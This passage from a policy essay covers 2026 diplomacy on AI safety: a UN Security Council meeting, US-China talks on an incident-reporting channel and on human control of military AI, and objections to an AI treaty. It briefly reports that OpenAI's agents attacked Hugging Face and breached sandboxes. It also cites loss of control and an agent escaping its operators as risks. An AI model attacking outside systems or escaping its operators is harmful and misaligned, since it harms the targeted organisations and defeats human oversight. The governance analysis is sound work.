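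Governments' interest in AI has grown quickly. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in September's General Debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. Mentioning AI in a speech takes far less commitment than joining a treaty, but AI is no longer a subject only for specialists.

On 23 September, during the same gathering, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Bengio had also spoken at an earlier, broader Council debate on AI, recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). This time he told members that the race between companies "is not a law of nature" but the result of choices. He warned of catastrophic misuse, loss of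 control and the concentration of power. Besides licences and insurance, he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design.

The company leaders who spoke after him supported parts of this. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and fast, accurate reporting of incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had targeted in July, suggested requiring developers to share complete records of what their agents did. All of them could accept shared reporting, which would be a modest but useful start. If somebody had circulated the early warnings of an incident like the Hugging Face breach, other developers might have checked their own sandboxes sooner.

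Governments disagreed more widely. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Xinhua report in Chinese, summarises several positions. France's foreign minister wanted shared rules within the UN, backed by oversight. Britain's foreign secretary stressed transparency from companies. Russia's representative agreed that people must keep control of AI but said that each state should decide its own controls. The American delegate, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. He also warned, according to the Center on International Cooperation, that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

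The Security Council can impose obligations on every state without waiting for ratifications. In 2004, for example, it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so a binding one on AI would pass only if those among them that reject the idea agreed to at least abstain.

Three weeks later, on 13 October, more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, published an open letter asking for an international body. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, reports that the body would standardise how developers contain AI during tests and keep a record of failures. Developers would report every security incident in which containment failed, and the reports would eventually become public. A body that sets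 standards and records accidents could not keep a dangerous model off the market, so the word "regulator" in the headline overstates its power. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would be closer to a regulator, because it would regulate the testing and release of models.

The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in September that she would invite the largest AI laboratories to talks on supporting their efforts to "pace the frontier", The Korea Times reported. The phrase echoes the AI employees' July request for tools to slow development. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has repeatedly proposed working with the European Union on AI safety. Countries like these could agree on rules fairly quickly, but few of the leading developers are based in them.

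### The United States and China

President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" on 14 September 2026, while his government was preparing to discuss those dangers with China. Talks in Beijing in May had produced nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked with Chinese officials on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

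The visit produced an agreement to create that channel and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the official statements side by side. They are almost identical, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other. A country would have good reason to call if its agents had attacked the other's hospitals by accident, but it might prefer to keep quiet if it had discovered a dangerous ability in its own model.

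Trump contradicted the spirit of the agreement within a day. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying on 26 September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He repeated the word "hoaxes" and argued against cooperating with China on AI "because we're leading by a lot". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that in early October he again rejected such calls and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies.

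His officials kept negotiating. On 11 November Bessent said he hoped to set up the risk-reporting channel with China and exchange views on standards for testing large models, according to the Phoenix news site (凤凰网) article *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Eight days later Trump and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

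BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. Bessent was more specific, saying on 20 November that both presidents thought humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers more than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is vaguer, because being "involved" could mean studying a target for an hour or approving a hundred targets in a minute. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

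The understanding is the closest the two leading AI powers have come to accepting a red line. It has no published text or inspections, and it does not address either of Bengio's main examples, which are a terrorist who gets help with a pathogen and an agent that escapes its operators.

China's public position is more favourable to international rules. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity". Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) summarises a speech on 24 November in which he asked for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and objected to countries that stretch national security too far and put up technological barriers. He didn't name the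 United States, but it had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. China would gain from a system that gave the UN more influence over AI and Washington less. Its concern about safety may still be sincere, but a willingness to admit foreign inspectors would be better evidence of that than its speeches.

China's guidance for its own developers suggests that the concern is more than diplomatic. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, published in September 2025 under the direction of the country's internet regulator, lists a loss of human control among the risks of AI. The framework isn't law, but it is some evidence that Chinese officials don't regard AI safety as purely a Western worry.

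### Objections to a treaty

#### Cheating

A government could sign a treaty and train a forbidden model in secret, just as the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and secretly developed them. Supporters can reply that inspectors only need to be likely to find an important violation in time. If a secret run takes four months and inspectors have a 30% chance of noticing it each month, they have about a 76% chance of noticing it before it ends. That might deter a government with a lot to lose.

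Detecting a violation only helps if somebody acts on it. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but the country still tested its first bomb 14 years later. An AI treaty would have to specify the response in advance, such as an immediate halt to chip sales, because a violator might finish training its model while diplomats were still arguing over the evidence.

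#### The advantage of staying out

Trump argued on 26 September that a country in the lead has nothing to gain from sharing. That is reasonable if the lead is large and permanent, but Bengio put the gap between the leading American and Chinese systems at no more than a year. The United States could lose a lead that small, and it would have more bargaining power if it negotiated before that happened.

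Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because comparable American models had tighter restrictions. Rules that bind only some countries can therefore weaken those countries' defenders as well as their attackers. A treaty that covered China would remove part of this disadvantage. Developers could also give vetted defenders fuller access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do to some extent.

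Treaties can also penalize countries that stay out. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Members of an AI treaty would have similar leverage by restricting access to AI chips, since a country without the best chips would struggle to keep up. This works on small and medium-sized countries, but it would not work if the United States or China stayed out.

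#### Concentrated power

A treaty could entrench whoever is ahead when it is signed. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it allowed only some countries to have nuclear weapons. Fu told the Council that major powers might use their dominance in AI for "digital hegemony", and Delangue worried about an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. An agency that could decide who may train frontier models would itself be powerful, and a government that gained control of it could use it to suppress competitors.

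Bengio shares this fear. Part of the answer is to separate the tasks, since an agency can count chips and examine records without owning any models. Countries without frontier AI could have seats on its board. It would also help if the strongest countries accepted the same inspections as everyone else, which the nuclear powers never fully did. But a treaty that limited training without sharing the benefits would give poorer countries little reason to support it.

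#### Slowness

In an analysis of the 2025 debate, the Stimson Center observed that AI evolves "faster than diplomatic consensus can form". The history of arms control supports this view. Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention throughout the 1980s, and it took effect only in 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention took much less time, largely because its drafters left out inspections. If negotiations on a comprehensive AI treaty began now, the systems it was meant to prevent could be built before it took effect.

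Governments can move faster when they are frightened. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962. By the following June, Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline, and in July American, Soviet and British negotiators settled a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks. However, they had been discussing a test ban for years, so much of the groundwork was done. This is a good argument for Bengio's advice to work on verification before there is any political will for a treaty.

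A treaty also has to keep up with the technology after it takes effect. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can update its list of chemicals without writing a new treaty. After the Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, they added that family of chemicals to the list, and the change took effect 27 months after the attack. Several generations of AI models can appear in that time. An AI treaty could let a technical committee change the training threshold within weeks, but governments would have to trust the committee with decisions worth billions of dollars to their companies. Sharing incident reports requires much less trust, and the United States and China could start as soon as they agree on what an incident is.
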